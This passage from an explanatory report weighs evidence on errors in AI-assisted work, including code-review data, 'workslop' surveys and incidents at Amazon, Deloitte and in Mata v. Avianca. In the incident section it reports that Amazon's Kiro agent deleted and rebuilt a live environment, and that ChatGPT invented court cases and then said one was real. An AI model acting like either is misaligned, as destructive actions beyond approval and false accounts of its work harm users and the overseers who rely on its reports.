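If human review had been catching many errors, they should have become more common. He and colleagues found no sign of this. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature. This is the strongest evidence so far against a rise in the error rate, because it covers the same developers over more than two years and counts problems that appeared after review.

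A steady error rate still means more errors when output grows. He et al. estimate that using AI multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than output as a whole, but the researchers can't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. If each faulty change does as much harm as before, the company suffers more harm overall.

Counting reverts also captures only errors that somebody noticed. With fewer people reading the code, a security flaw could go unnoticed for months, and code that is merely hard to maintain might never be reverted. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. Their comparison of job grades covers output but not reverts, so it does not show whether junior engineers' changes failed more often than senior engineers' changes.

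Conditions at the company also favoured AI, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending on tools. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Workslop

Outside software, the main evidence about careless AI-assisted work comes from a survey. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. Nolan (2025) reported in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that 40% had received some in the past month and spent just under two hours dealing with each case.

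Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that the survey asked about work that people believed came from AI and that was unhelpful, low-quality or apparently done with too little effort. People cannot always tell whether AI wrote something, and may suspect it more readily when the work is bad. The survey also did not ask how much poor work colleagues had sent before AI, or how often AI-assisted work had been useful. Some senders might have written something equally bad without AI. A tenth of respondents said that workslop made its sender seem more capable, creative and trustworthy, which suggests to Collins that some of them answered carelessly.

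BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would be about $22 million a year. Both figures rely on people's own estimates of their time, and count all of that time as wasted because of AI.

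Estimates of how many people send workslop vary even more. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives 18% of those who use AI at work, while *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) gives 53% of respondents. The higher figure uses a low threshold, since it includes anyone who said that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was poor.

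The survey gives little reason to blame workslop on the least competent employees. Peers sent it to each other most often, but 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. These shares don't show which rank sends more per person, since almost everyone has a manager but only some people have staff. In one case, a manager put a researcher's findings into ChatGPT, which produced incorrect results and a discussion full of jargon.

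Niederhoffer and colleagues blame workslop on overwork and vague orders to use AI. They found that people who felt competent and in control with AI tools were half as likely to send it. But people rated their own competence and control, and those with more time may both feel more in control and check their work better. One of the three authors runs BetterUp, which sells services to improve how employees work, so the company gains if employers accept that workslop is a management problem.

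Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report on a larger survey that asked 32,352 workers in 47 countries about their own checking. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 55% said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The 66% includes people who did so once on something trivial. The research had funding linked to the accounting firm KPMG. The concealment still matters for review, because a manager who doesn't know that AI wrote a document may not think to check whether its sources exist.

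### Large errors that became public

Public incidents can show how a serious error gets through, but not whether such errors have become more common, because journalists have more reason to report a failure when AI is involved and many failures never come to light.

Amazon's retail website had four severe failures within a week in early March 2026. In one, shoppers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that the *Financial Times* and CNBC obtained. A note for a meeting about the failures listed changes made with help from generative AI as one factor in a series of incidents over several months, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI in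 this way and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the failures involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that failure, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting one user's error have such a broad effect.

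The reports also conflict about junior staff. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, repeats the *Financial Times*'s report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but includes Amazon's denial. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* states the rule as fact. Even if the rule existed, it would show only that managers thought junior engineers' changes needed more checking, not that juniors had caused the failures. None of these accounts gives the experience level of the engineer who followed the bad advice. A senior engineer might have believed it too, since it came from the company's own documentation. Meta's specialists had restricted their agent to approved documents to avoid this kind of mistake.

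Job cuts are another possible cause. The *Financial Times* story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that several engineers blamed them for a daily increase in less severe incidents. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 office workers in October and another 16,000 in January. With fewer people to check changes and respond to problems, more errors would get through even if everyone who remained was highly skilled.

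An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, points to missing checks. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the incident. On either account, the agent's mistake took effect because the usual limits on access or approval were missing, and nothing suggests that the engineers were unskilled.

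The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte's Australian firm A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system from Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October. The firm refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee, according to a press release from the Australian Greens, an opposition party (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025).

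The errors got past both Deloitte and its client. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 of them after publication. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. He told the press he knew at once that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", according to The Republic's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Emails published by DEWR show that a senior official demanded an explanation from Deloitte on the same day that a journalist passed on an academic's concerns. But the correction was incomplete, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed another update in February 2026.

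Rudge's expertise let him spot the invented book immediately, but anyone could have discovered it was invented by looking up the references. Low skill therefore seems a poor explanation for the failure to catch the errors. It may have contributed to them, but the published accounts do not identify who drafted those passages or how senior they were. Fortune (2025) later reported invented research in a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, which makes it harder to blame one careless employee.

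The size of the error is also unclear. Both Deloitte and the department say the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. A critic in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such a method. If the recommendations were sound, the damage was mostly to Deloitte's reputation and to confidence in the review.

Court filings with invented citations show that very experienced people make the same mistake. In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised law for more than 30 years. He knew how to check a citation but did not know that ChatGPT could invent one. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca trusted him and signed the brief without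 reading the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

### Giving reviewers enough time

In the arithmetic at the start of this section, a team can let fewer errors through by producing less, making fewer errors or catching more of them. The simplest way is to produce no more than people can check. If the imaginary team limited itself to ten AI-assisted reports a week and its reviewer again missed only 20% of errors, it would let through 10 × 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.12 errors a week, fewer than before it had AI. The team would give up the extra output, but its authors would still save time on each report.

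A team that wants the extra output can focus its checking on the reports where an error would cost the most. Suppose the reviewer still has five hours for the thirty reports. An error in any one of ten of them would cost $10,000, and an error in any one of the other twenty would cost $1,000.

| | Errors that escape per week | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every report | 0.9 | $3,600 |
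| Half an hour on the ten important reports, none on the rest | 1.32 | $2,400 |

The second plan lets through more errors, but they do a third less damage in total. It works only if the team knows in advance which reports matter. That was hard to know at Amazon, where one engineer's mistake spread further than the company's systems should have allowed. Limiting how far any one change can reach would help in such cases, because it reduces the damage from errors that reviewers miss.

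He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes can go ahead without human review, and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. Their company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it recorded the gain in output but not the fall in human checking. Asdaque and colleagues suggest extra reviewers for less experienced authors and training in how to verify AI-generated code. Training authors could reduce the number of errors before the code reaches reviewers. Neither paper tested its recommendations.

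### Automated tests

Automated tests help because they can check many reports quickly without becoming less thorough. If a test caught half of the imaginary team's errors before review, the number that got through review would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 a week, and running the test on thirty reports would take no longer than a reviewer takes to open one. A program that looked up every citation could have caught the invented papers Deloitte cited and the invented cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca*.

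But tests catch only what somebody thought to test for. A citation checker would pass a real paper even if it does not support the claim. In the hiring exercise, participants' models would have scored very well on an accuracy test, even though an agent had made up the labels they predicted. An agent that writes a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Somebody who knows the subject still has to decide what a correct result would look like.

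Automated review by another AI model is more flexible, but its value is less certain. At the company that doubled its output, it covered 84% of pull requests, and the share of reverts did not rise. This may be because the automated reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, or because the human reviews that no longer took place had never caught many. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers.

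### Written rules for coding agents

Teams can also try to prevent errors by writing rules in files that the agent reads before it starts work. A rule might forbid unexplained numbers in the code, or require the agent to run a style check before it finishes. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted coding agents and had such files with projects that had adopted agents but had no such files. The table shows changes in projects whose first AI tool was an agent, relative to similar projects without agents.

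| After adopting an agent | No written rules | Written rules or other shared instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added | +48% | +69% |
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Automatic warnings about likely problems | +24% | +14% |

Complexity, meaning how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 27% in projects with written rules. That was about half the rise in projects without them, even though the projects with rules added more code.

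The evidence that the rules made the difference is weak. The margins of error are wide enough that the two groups' differences in complexity and warnings could both be due to chance. The projects with rules were also more popular and more active before they adopted agents, so they may have had better developers, stricter reviewers or access to better models. Fewer than 4% of them had written their rules before the month they adopted an agent. Some may have added rules because the agent was causing problems, which would make the rules look less useful than they are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as an idea for further research.

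They also checked only whether the files existed, not their quality. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never changed 74% of such files after first saving them. Out-of-date instructions could do harm, as the old wiki page did at Amazon. A few pages of rules take little effort to write, so a team can reasonably try them on this evidence, but it would be unwise to review less because of them.
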